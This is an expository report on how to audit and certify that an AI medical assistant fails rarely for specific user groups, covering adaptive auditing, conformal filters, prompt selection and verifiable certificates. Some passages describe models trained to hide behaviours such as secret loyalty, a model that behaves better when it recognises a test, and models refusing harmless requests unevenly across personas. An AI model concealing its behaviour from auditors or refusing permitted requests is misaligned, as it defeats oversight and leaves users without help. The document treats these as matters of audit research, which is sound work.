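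### Predicting failure rates for later groups

The company could instead train a second model to estimate the chance that each response is a failure, then average those estimates over whatever group a customer names. For the average to be reliable, the estimates must be right for that group, not just for users as a whole. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call the property they aim for multicalibration.

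A predictor is calibrated if the event happens in about 10% of the cases to which it assigns a 10% risk. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group above a minimum size in a specified class, including overlapping groups. The algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a predicted risk at which the predictions are miscalibrated, then corrects them. That search is again as hard as weak agnostic learning in the worst case.

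Multicalibration makes the forecasts accurate, but it doesn't make the assistant safer. If the assistant fails teenagers 20% of the time and the predictor gives each of their conversations a risk of 20%, the predictor can be perfectly calibrated for them. The forecasts may also be too coarse for the clinic. If the predictor's permitted error is one percentage point, an average predicted risk of 0.5% is consistent with a true rate of 1.5%. The guarantee also covers only groups that a program can identify from the recorded data, so it can't cover teenagers if the predictor never receives any sign of age.

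Researchers have applied multicalibration to language models, but mainly to estimate whether answers are correct. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains that ordinary calibration isn't enough because confidence scores can be too high for questions about academic citations and too low for questions about state capitals, yet right on average. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) also gives the predictor the model's written reasoning. Both papers define groups by prompts and responses, such as questions about medicine, whereas the clinic would need groups of users and a predictor of harm.

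### Is a late choice gerrymandering?

The company may object that a customer who names a group after the audit can always find one that makes the assistant look bad. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of unfairness to the people it misclassified. A company could also exploit this by choosing a group for which the assistant looks safe.

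The objection is right if the bound isn't corrected for the number of groups. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of the time for every group, and an auditor runs 299 tests on each of 1,000 separate groups. Each group has only a 0.24% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one group shows none is 91%. The auditor could then pick that group and offer an apparently sound certificate that its failure rate is below 1%. If the auditor applied the Bonferroni correction and required 986 tests without a failure, the chance that any group would pass would be about 2 in a million.

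Collecting new data also resolves the objection. The auditor can use the first sample to find an interesting group, then run 299 new tests on it as if it had been named from the start. A group with a true rate of 2% would pass only 0.24% of the time. To flag groups in an infinite family, Cherian and Candès similarly recommend using half the data to find candidates and the other half to test them. These methods assume that early results don't influence which conversations the auditor tests next.

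Naming a group late is therefore legitimate if the bound already covers it or if the tests are new. An unfamiliar group is not necessarily gerrymandered. Hsu and colleagues recall *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system. The court refused to let them sue specifically as Black women, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate. But race and sex were recorded, so an auditor could have listed the combination before seeing any results.

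If the company alone writes the list of groups, it can leave out those it expects to do badly. Customers and regulators should be able to add groups before the judges' verdicts arrive. The company has little reason to refuse, because going from 1,000 groups to a million adds only 687 clean tests per group.

### What researchers have tested on language models

| Method | Evidence on language models | Other evidence |
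|---|---|---|
| Conditional value at risk | Zollo and colleagues: toxicity in chat, medical summaries and code | Li and colleagues: warfarin doses and CLIP |
| Bootstrap audit of many groups | None from Cherian and Candès | Recidivism, income and synthetic data |
| Search for the worst group | None from Kearns and colleagues or Hsu and colleagues | Theory, plus classifiers on crime data |
| Multicalibration | Scores for the reliability of answers | Theory for general predictors |
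| Certification under bounded shift | None from Kang and colleagues | Classifiers on six fairness datasets |

The table omits the p/m limit and the Bonferroni correction because they are arithmetic on an exact bound. They work for any system, as long as the sample is random and the verdicts are right.

An experiment with language models shows why each group needs a separate check. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) tests a system in which several models discuss a question, then either answer or defer. The researchers set one threshold for answering on each pooled dataset, then checked individual subjects. The system did well or deferred on most subjects, but on law questions and three kinds of reasoning task, only 71 to 81% of its answers were right. As in the work on multicalibration, these groups are kinds of question rather than kinds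 of user.

For the clinic, the exact bound with a Bonferroni correction is the safest choice because it needs no large-sample approximation and no second model. The company has to record ages, or keep enough information to determine them later. If it discards that information after the audit, it can still give the clinic the p/m limit, but it can't count the failures among teenagers.

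## What follows when auditors choose groups as they test?

An auditor who can get only a few dozen expert labels will rarely test conversations at random. If the assistant gives a bad answer about dieting, the auditor will naturally ask more questions about dieting and stop once the problem is clear. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the bounds for fixed lists of groups no longer apply, because earlier results determine which conversations the auditor tests and how many.

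### How testers look for weak groups

Many searches start from expert guesses. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. A language model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots. It tried to provoke a harmful response, stopping when it judged that it had succeeded or after ten turns. Another model then rated the chatbot's behavior. The ratings were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But chatbots also responded badly to users with that disorder who wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help with something risky. The average for each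 condition would hide these failures. A grid like this can't reveal a group that the experts left out, and this one doesn't include age as a dimension.

What testers find also depends on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave one attacking model 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad kind of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions. If a test finds no failures, the wording of its instructions may therefore be the reason.

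Other testers collect failures first and look for patterns afterwards. *ProbeLLM*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), starts from benchmark questions and has a language model write new ones, either on unexplored topics or as variations on questions that have already produced errors. It tests more heavily where errors are common, then clusters the failures by the kind of mistake. A language model describes each cluster, using similar questions that the tested model answered correctly to mark where the weakness ends. *ProbeLLM* found 19 clusters of failures for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4 from existing benchmarks, and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2.

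These clusters are useful to a developer but aren't yet groups in the clinic's sense, because nobody knows what share of real use each one represents. ProbeLLM also uses only questions with checkable answers, and a distressed teenager's message seldom has one. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, came closer to groups of people by searching for sets of comments, such as those about one demographic, on which a toxicity classifier made systematic errors. For several sets, the search worked well using only 2 to 10% of the available labels for which comments belonged to the set. The sets again contained comments about people rather than messages from them.

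Language models can also propose the patterns themselves. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to search for harmless behaviours in other models, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing cats of a particular colour. They checked each reported behaviour with 100 new queries. The average false discovery rate of the five search methods ranged from 27 to 93% on the text tasks and from 51 to 67% on the image tasks. In one task, the same method had a false discovery rate of 83% when a Gemini model ran the search and 8% when a Claude model did. An auditor who accepts such reports without a statistical test could easily lead the company to try to fix problems that don't exist.

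### Why ordinary p-values fail

An auditor would usually test a group by calculating a p-value, as when flagging groups on a fixed list. Suppose the standard is a failure rate of at most 10%, the assistant's true rate is exactly 10%, and the auditor reports a problem whenever the p-value falls below 5%. Calculating the p-value once, after 20 responses, gives a 4.3% chance of a false alarm. Calculating it after every response and stopping as soon as it falls below 5% raises that chance to 9.1% within the same 20 responses. If the auditor can keep testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) identifies this kind of stopping as p-hacking, a major reason many published scientific findings fail to replicate.

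If an auditor drops the groups that look fine and keeps testing the ones that look bad, the combined sample represents neither the whole population nor any single group, so its failure rate doesn't estimate the rate for either. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because it requires the auditor to list the groups before testing.

### Two hypotheses about the same audit

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, deal with this by changing the question. Instead of estimating a failure rate, the auditor tests two hypotheses:

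- **The safety hypothesis:** every group with a mass of at least ε has a success rate of at least q.
- **The search hypothesis:** within its first m tests, this auditor's strategy will settle on groups whose success rate is below q.

Strong evidence against the safety hypothesis shows that some group is failing. Strong evidence against the search hypothesis means that the assistant has passed this particular audit. (Zhou and colleagues call the two hypotheses the model's null and the auditor's null.)

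For each hypothesis, the auditor keeps a running measure of evidence called an e-process. It works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis before each test, at odds that are fair, or worse than fair, if the hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) uses the same picture: large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis, because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. In symbols, an e-process E satisfies

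E[E_T] ≤ 1

for every stopping rule T when the hypothesis is true. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that E ever reaches 1/α to at most α. For a 5% risk of error, the threshold is 20. This limit holds however the gambler chooses the next bet and whenever the gambler decides to leave.

### A worked example

Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and the auditor bets that the chosen group's rate is 70%. After each result, the auditor multiplies the evidence against the requirement by the result's probability at a 70% success rate divided by its probability at 90%. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.70/0.90) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is 95%, the average is about 0.89, and the evidence tends to shrink.

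Three failures in a row give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which passes the threshold of 20. An audit with one success would also pass it:

| Test | Group the auditor chooses | Result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People asking about medicines | Success | 0.78 |
| 2 | People asking about sleep | Failure | 2.33 |
| 3 | People asking about sleep | Failure | 7.0 |
| 4 | People asking about dieting | Failure | 21.0 |

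The auditor can now reject the safety hypothesis. Changing groups during testing is allowed because the hypothesis covers all of them, so if it is true, every bet is fair. But the failures came from two groups, so the auditor can't conclude from this result which group the assistant fails. To show that it fails people asking about sleep in particular, the auditor would need new tests on that group alone.

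How quickly the evidence grows depends on how well the bet matches the group. The evidence typically reaches 20 after about 20 tests if the group's true failure rate is 30%, and after about 160 tests if the rate is 20%. If the rate is 15%, the evidence tends to shrink, even though the group is failing. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor update the guessed failure rate after each result. They also divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times, so an auditor who loses early bets while searching still has some of the stake left after finding a weak group.

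The clinic could use the same method for its own group by betting on success. To show that the teenagers' failure rate is below 1%, it might bet that the rate is 0.2%. Each success then multiplies the evidence by 0.998/0.99, and 373 clean tests take it past 20. The fixed plan needs only 299 tests, but with this method the clinic may look at the results after every test and continue for as long as it likes. A failure divides the evidence by five, which takes about 200 more clean tests to make up. If the clinic bet that the assistant never fails, it would need only 299 clean tests, but a single failure would reduce the evidence to zero.

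### Naming the groups that fail

A company that wants to repair its assistant needs to know which groups are failing. Madras and colleagues keep a separate e-process for each pattern and then apply the e-BH procedure, a counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg. Given K patterns and a permitted false discovery rate of α, e-BH finds the largest k for which the k patterns with the most evidence each have evidence of at least K/(k × α), and accepts those k patterns. If the auditor tests 20 patterns at a rate of 10%, a pattern accepted alone needs evidence of at least 200, but if five are accepted together, each needs only 40. The guarantee on the false discovery rate holds however the patterns overlap, unlike the usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg.

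Adding this step to the five search methods lowered their average false discovery rates to at most 2% on text, but the rates on images still ranged from 7 to 19%, some of them above the 10% target. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the patterns were too vague to check properly. With the added step, the methods also lost an average of 36% of their true discoveries. The researchers' own method, DISCO, adjusts K to the number of patterns it actually tests, whereas a simpler version has to fix a maximum in advance. DISCO made about seven true discoveries per run, compared with just over four for the simpler version, and its average false discovery rate was at most 1%. Nobody has yet shown that DISCO works as well for safety failures, which are rarer than the habits in these experiments and harder to judge.

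### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The researchers assigned each question a probability of a correct answer, rather than having a language model answer it, and made chemistry the weak subject. The required success rate was 85%, the minimum group mass was 5%, and the auditor could request at most 250 labels. The auditor was a program that predicted the success rate from each question's text, retrained after every label, and concentrated on the questions with the lowest predictions.

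Each setting was run 100 times. When there was no failing group, no method reported one. This is consistent with the promised 5% limit on false alarms, but the chemistry questions had success rates of 92 to 96% in this setting, so false alarms were unlikely there. When there was a failing group, the adaptive auditor found it much more often than auditors with a strategy fixed in advance. The version with updated guesses and staggered bets did best.

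In the quickest audits, which took 15 to 25 labels, the researchers had told the auditor where the weakness was. The figure of about 20 observations therefore applies to confirming a well-founded suspicion about a badly failing group. An auditor who has to find the group first needs more.

In their other main experiment, they audited a real system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. Experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 labels. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time on whether a patient was a high priority. Eleven categories fell below the required rate of 83%. Over 40 runs, the adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories most, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it. This is good evidence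 that the search works on real text when weak groups are common and experts have already supplied the answers. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, and the groups were kinds of information rather than kinds of patient.

### What a passed audit proves

A failing group refutes the claim that every group is safe, however the auditor found it. But a single bad response proves less. Kaur calculates that one failure in 520 tests favours a true failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a rate of 1% would usually produce about five failures.

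Passing an audit is even weaker evidence about every group. Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor can't usefully test the search hypothesis before test m, since a strategy that has found nothing so far might be about to find a failing group. From then on, the auditor bets that the assistant will succeed. If the required rate is 90%, the auditor bets on a rate of 98% and m is 40, then 36 successes in a row are enough, so the assistant could pass after about 75 tests. Passing shows only that the auditor's strategy hadn't settled on failing groups. In the GPQA experiment, auditors with fixed strategies often passed systems that had a failing group.

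Zhou and colleagues assume that the strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that if any group above the minimum mass is failing, the strategy will eventually choose only groups with success rates below q. Passing the audit then becomes equivalent to the safety hypothesis as m grows without limit. Some strategies meet this condition, such as random sampling combined with a model that learns the success rate for every kind of prompt. But the theorem doesn't give the number of tests a real auditor would need.

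Kaur offers a way to measure how good a real auditor is. Let d be the chance that an audit reports a problem in an unsafe model, and f the chance that it reports one in a safe model. A clean audit multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − d) / (1 − f).

If d is 90%, a clean audit cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value when f is 10%, but only to two-thirds when f is 85%, because the auditor then flags almost everything. Estimating d requires a positive control, a model the tester knows is unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their audits catch them.

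For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 positive controls by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

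If a model has a 50% chance of having such a behavior and the auditor never raises a false alarm, the chance is still 39% after a clean audit with ordinary chat, and 30% after one with the best tool. Even these figures overstate how well the agent did, because it always made ten guesses and someone else had to work out whether any was right. Stronger auditing models may well do better, but the company would have to measure that.

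Several different audits are likely to reveal more than repeats of the same audit, which tend to miss the same things. The default agent found one planted behavior, excessive deference to users, in 17 of 64 runs, while an agent that could also read transcripts from another auditing program found it in 41. The default agent did better on a behavior related to animal welfare, finding it in 60 runs compared with 37 for the other agent.

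### Open-ended text

Consistency is especially hard for open-ended conversations. Many teenagers never mention their age, so the auditor needs a record of age, or a judge who knows it, before including the clinic's group in the search.

A search can also miss a group because it is too small. Zhou and colleagues looked for groups with at least 5% of cases, a minimum that would exclude teenagers, who have 2% of the assistant's conversations. Lowering the minimum gives the auditor many more groups to consider and fewer examples of each. Searches also miss many patterns that researchers have deliberately planted in the data. In *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which tests how well AI agents discover hypotheses in data, the best agent recovered only 51% of the planted patterns.

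The guarantee also requires the auditor to draw each conversation at random from the chosen group, which can be any group above the minimum mass. Most red-teamers write their own prompts, and a question crafted to cause trouble may represent hardly any real users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a failing group found this way may be smaller than the stated minimum, and that a clean result applies only to the mix of prompts the auditor can produce. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass on any mix of prompts.

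Random sampling can support the safety hypothesis without any assumption about the auditor's skill. If 598 conversations drawn at random from all users contain no failures, the p/m limit implies with 95% confidence that no group with at least 5% of conversations has a failure rate above 10%. This sample requires about eight times as many labels as the 75-test audit. The company could use adaptive tests to find and fix weak groups, then draw a new random sample to certify the repaired assistant.

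## Can filtering a model's outputs give each group a guarantee?

The tests and audits described so far measure how often the assistant fails, and the company has to repair it if the rate is too high. Instead of repairing the assistant, the company could control what reaches users. It could withhold answers that look risky, delete doubtful statements or switch to a safer system prompt, and use test data to choose a setting that keeps failures below the clinic's limit.

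### Setting a threshold

Conformal prediction is a standard statistical method for choosing such a setting. Suppose a scoring model gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the company releases only answers that score above a threshold. The company collects 99 random conversations, and experts find that three of the answers fail, with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. For each conversation, the company records the lowest threshold that would have prevented a failure, which is 0 for the 96 acceptable answers and the answer's own score for the other three.

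To let failures through at most 1% of the time, the company sorts the 99 values and takes the one in position

⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.99⌉ = 99,

where n is the number of conversations, α is the permitted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 99th value is 0.7, so the company releases only answers with a confidence above 0.7. If it permitted a rate of 2%, it would take the 98th value, 0.5.

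The next conversation also has a lowest safe threshold, which nobody has observed yet. If the conversation comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds all the others at most 1% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are useless, but the company then has to withhold many good answers.

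The argument depends on the new conversation resembling the old ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) points out that this condition can fail when users phrase their questions differently or when the model that writes the answers changes. The company would therefore have to set the threshold again after each round of fine-tuning.

The company needs only 99 conversations for a limit of 1%, while the clinic needed 299 tests, because conformal prediction keeps the failure rate below 1% on average over all the samples the company might have drawn. With any one sample of 99, there is about a 37% chance that the resulting filter lets failures through more than 1% of the time. If the company collects 299 conversations and again takes the highest value, that chance falls to 5%, which matches the clinic's certificate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes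 both kinds of guarantee and suggests the stricter one when a single violation would be serious and there is enough data.

### Removing doubtful claims

A filter can also keep part of an answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) have GPT-4 split its answers into separate claims and score its confidence in each, then delete every claim that scores below a threshold. To set the threshold, they find the lowest value for each answer in the calibration data at which every remaining claim is true, then choose among these values by the same ranking rule. A suitable threshold always exists because they count an empty answer as correct.

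The filter raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for short factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

These guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over everyone. Like an overall failure rate, they can hide poor results for one group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

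### A warning from Alzheimer's research

Conformal methods are older and better tested in numerical prediction than in language models. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) audited forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. Each forecast came with a band that should contain the patient's later measurements 90% or 95% of the time. The audit's 68 checks covered two groups of patients, two forecasting models, and a high-risk subgroup for each of nine attributes, such as age, genetic risk and severity of dementia.

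Coverage was correct overall but too low for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of the 68 checks. The paper's summary attributes all 57 failures to bands calibrated for the whole population. But in the main text, a check seems to count as failed if either of two standard methods fell short, one of which calibrates each subgroup separately. The population-wide bands alone fell short in 44% of checks, or about 30.

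The shortfall was concentrated among patients at clinical risk, whose coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points below the target. Demographic groups had no shortfall on average, although some, such as patients aged 80 or over, also had coverage below the target.

Zhong and colleagues identify two causes. Some patients are harder to predict, so a band wide enough for most people is too narrow for them, and more data from the whole population won't help. Calibrating on the subgroup alone corrects this but can leave too few patients. With n calibration patients, a band as wide as their largest error covers a new patient with probability n/(n + 1), so a 95% band needs at least 19 patients from the subgroup. By the same formula, the clinic would need at least 99 conversations with teenagers for a limit of 1%, even if it accepted a guarantee that holds only on average over samples.

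The repair calibrates each subgroup separately, pools more of the available data and keeps each subgroup's band at least as wide as the population's. It brought 91% of the high-risk checks up to the target but failed for some of the smallest groups, particularly patients with two risk factors.

### Why no filter can promise this to everyone

A separate guarantee for each patient would be ideal, but earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman proved that this is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the predictions are useless. If patients differ in some continuous measurement, the calibration data will almost never include anyone exactly like the next patient. That patient could be an exception, so a method that has to be right for everyone must give infinitely wide ranges.

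Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could at least cover every group above a minimum size δ. The p/m limit implies that keeping the overall error rate below α × δ is one crude way to do this. They proved that no method can do essentially better, measured by the width of its predictions, if it has to work for every possible group and every data distribution.

To meet the clinic's limit of 1% in every group with at least 2% of conversations, the overall rate would have to stay below 0.02%. The ranking rule would need at least 4,999 calibration conversations, and the filter would probably withhold a great deal. The theorem is about ranges for numbers, so it doesn't show exactly how much text a filter would have to remove.

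### Guarantees for a chosen list of groups

A guarantee for each group becomes possible if the company chooses the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, it can set a threshold for each, such as one for teenagers and another for adults. Overlapping groups are harder because one person can belong to more than one, as a Portuguese-speaking teenager does.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) solves this by letting the threshold vary with the user or question. In the simplest version, the threshold is a starting value plus an adjustment for each group the user or question belongs to. For example, if the starting value is 0.5 and the adjustments are 0.2 for teenagers and 0.1 for Portuguese speakers, the threshold for a Portuguese-speaking teenager is 0.8.

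A type of regression finds the adjustments. For a permitted failure rate of 1%, it charges 0.99 for each unit by which a threshold is too low to prevent a failure, and 0.01 for each unit by which it is higher than necessary. Because being too lenient costs 99 times as much, the best fit leaves the threshold high enough in about 99% of each group's conversations. The calculation also includes the new conversation, trying out possible values for its unknown lowest safe threshold. With a small random adjustment, the result is

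P(acceptable | G) = 1 − α for every group G on the list.

The groups can overlap, and the same method can protect against a chosen family of changes in the mix of users. But to protect Portuguese-speaking teenagers, the company has to list them as their own group, even if it has already listed teenagers and Portuguese speakers.

Filtering suits a clinic that names its group after training, because the company only has to recalibrate the filter. The company still needs labelled conversations from that group, and it has to finalize the list before it sees the experts' verdicts.

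The guarantee again holds on average over possible samples. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds how far a group's rate can be from the target for a single sample. The bound is larger when there are more groups or the group is smaller. For a group with 2% of conversations, reducing just one part of the bound to half a percentage point would take about 860 million calibration examples. A bound this general is very cautious, and the clinic would do much better to set a threshold from 299 of its own teenagers' conversations.

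### What the guarantee costs in deleted text

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applied the method to answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The first dataset, MedLFQA, combines four sets of health questions, about 4,850 in all. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. Language models had written many of the reference answers, so a "true" claim here is one that agrees with the reference.

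The filter kept only 24% of claims on average when it used a standard confidence score and had to guarantee a 90% chance of no false claims. This score measures how often a claim reappears when the model answers the same question again. Cherian and colleagues trained a better combination of scores, which raised the figure to 39%. The filter still deleted more than half of the claims, and its guarantee was much weaker than the clinic's 99%.

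Another version of the method keeps more of the text by lowering the guaranteed probability that it contains no errors. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee allowed nearly all of it to stay. Across the dataset, this version usually kept at least 70% of the claims, with guarantees between 50% and 85%. The stated probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct. Knowing that medical advice has a 63% chance of containing no errors is useful to a doctor who can check it, but a frightened teenager can do little with that information.

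The second dataset consists of generated biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, grouped by how many views each page received. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. The new method kept the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity, but only by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. The filter still had to allow up to three false claims per biography, because it could rarely have promised more than a 50% chance of no false claims.

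Other methods try to keep more of the text. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines scores from several models and keeps substantially more claims than earlier filters, though it notes that stronger guarantees for groups usually mean withholding more. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole answers that score well instead of deleting parts of an answer. This helps most when claims depend on each other, as when "take it with food" becomes useless because the filter has deleted the name of the medicine.

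### Choosing a safer prompt

The company can also change the assistant's behavior through its system prompt. In Prompt Risk Control, Zollo and colleagues reject any prompt whose upper bound on harm is too high, then choose the most helpful of the rest. They tested this on a chatbot with 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 user messages, requiring 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would have a toxicity score below 0.05.

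The chatbot exceeded this limit on new messages when given the most helpful prompt overall, and it answered one request by suggesting sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. It stayed within the limit and refused that request when given the prompt that the method chose.

This limit doesn't protect each group, so the clinic could instead bound the conditional value at risk or, more simply, test the candidate prompts on its own teenagers' questions. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts, each prompt needs 597 clean tests instead of 299. The company can reuse the same 597 questions for every prompt, but the pediatricians would have to judge nearly 12,000 responses.

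Zollo and colleagues also adapted their bounds to a new population that has questions but no verdicts. They moved from ordinary messages to deliberately harmful ones and bounded the median toxicity score. The uncorrected bound was 0.00078, slightly below the actual median of 0.00083, so it failed. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the actual median.

The correction assumes that a given question carries the same risk in both populations. A clinic for teenagers can't rely on this if the data leave out the user's age.

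### A bound for every prompt

Domain certification, the guide-model method from Emde and colleagues, limits the probability of each off-topic answer for every prompt, so the limit holds for any group. But there are so many possible off-topic answers that these separate limits don't usefully limit the total probability of going off topic. For example, a system could give 10 billion different off-topic answers, each with a probability of one in 10 billion, and so go off topic every time. Strict limits also reduce performance. When Emde and colleagues tightened the limit on each answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, the system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 66.7% to 47.7%.

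Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, greatly reduce this problem by starting from a pretrained guide model and training it on both medical and off-topic answers. The original guide, which was trained from scratch, rejected more than half of good medical answers at every useful setting when tested with a more varied set of off-topic conversations. Their best version scored 72.4% on the medical benchmark even at the stricter limit, almost the same as the 72.5% they measured with no limit.

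Better guides don't extend the guarantee to harmful medical advice. In tests on convincing but false medical answers, the best guide had an F1 score of 0.80. It caught many of the false answers, but there is no guaranteed limit on how many it would miss.

The guide also ignores the prompt, so it can't adapt to the question. Zhang and colleagues repeat an example from the original paper, in which "once a year" is a good answer about tax returns and a terrible one about showers. For the same reason, the guide can't adapt to a user's age or illness.

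### Who goes without an answer?

A filter can meet any limit on harmful answers by releasing nothing, so the clinic needs to know whether a failure rate is a share of all questions or only of those answered. Suppose a filter withholds 95% of answers to teenagers, and half of those it releases are harmful. The failure rate is then 2.5% of all the teenagers' questions, but 50% of those answered.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) prevents this trick by bounding the failure rate among released answers. Its standard formula adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, where n is the number of released answers and δ is the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. With no observed failures, certifying a failure rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence would take about 18,400 released answers. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the exact bound requires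 only 299.

Even equal failure rates among released answers can hide very different treatment, as these invented figures show.

| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers withheld | 100 | 400 |
| Harmful answers released | 9 | 6 |
| Failure rate among released answers | 1% | 1% |
| Withheld answers to people who urgently needed help | 5 | 20 |
| Failure rate per question if those count as failures | 1.4% | 2.6% |

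Filters that equalize failure rates can easily produce this pattern. If the scoring model is less reliable for teenagers, the filter has to be stricter with them to reach the same failure rate, much as it deleted more claims about obscure people. The group whose answers were worst before filtering is then left with the fewest.

Language models refuse unevenly even without an added filter. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models harmless tasks along with a persona, such as a person of a particular race or religion. The models refused 14.68% of the time on average. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. These were mostly older models, and a persona in a prompt isn't a real user, so the figures may not apply to the clinic's assistant. Much other research, including *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), compares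 refusals by the group a harmful request is about, rather than by the group of the user who is refused.

An unnecessary refusal burdens the user even when nobody is in danger. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes people who have to negotiate for an answer that others get immediately, or give up.

The theorem from Cherian and colleagues assumes that an empty answer does no harm and that deleting a claim never makes an answer worse. Both assumptions are reasonable for counting false statements, but they can fail for safety, which undermines the theorem's guarantee. Refusing to answer can harm a teenager who has just mentioned suicide, and deleting "don't take this with alcohol" can turn safe advice into dangerous advice.

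The company could replace refusals with a fixed reply, written by clinicians, that gives a crisis line and offers to connect the teenager to a person. The pediatricians should judge whether that reply is good enough. They should therefore test the whole system on randomly chosen conversations, including those in which the filter withheld an answer, and count a withheld answer as a failure if it left a teenager without help they needed. The exact bound then applies without assuming that withholding an answer is safe. The certificate should also include the share of answers withheld from teenagers and from everyone else, because a low failure rate alone can't show that teenagers are getting useful answers.

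## How can an outsider check a certificate?

The company that sells the assistant will often write the certificate too, and it gains from a good result, so the clinic needs a certificate specific enough for someone else to check. The table gives an example for the clinic's teenage patients and shows how the company could mislead in each entry.

| Entry | What the certificate says | How it could mislead | What would catch it |
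|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Fingerprints of the weights, system prompt, tools, filters and settings | Patients get a cheaper or altered version | A proof of which model ran, or a comparison of replies |
| Group | Patients aged 13 to 17 in the clinic's records | The company leaves out patients who are hard to match or get bad answers | The clinic draws up the list and counts exclusions |
| Sampling source | 773 random conversations from the clinic's own traffic | The company picks easy conversations or misstates the mix | A sealed draw from a complete log |
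| Judge | Two pediatricians who know the patient's age | The company hires lenient judges or edits their verdicts | A second panel, chosen by the clinic, relabels a random part |
| Threshold | Failures in fewer than 1% of conversations, so at most three in the sample | The company redefines "failure" after seeing the results | A definition and test plan filed before the audit |
| Confidence | 95% | The company repeats the audit until it passes | A register of every audit, including failed ones |
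| Expiry | Six months after issue | The company keeps advertising an old result | A platform or clinic system that checks the date automatically |
| Voiding events | Any change of configuration, or a new kind of patient | The company calls new fine-tuning "maintenance" | Fingerprint checks at random times |

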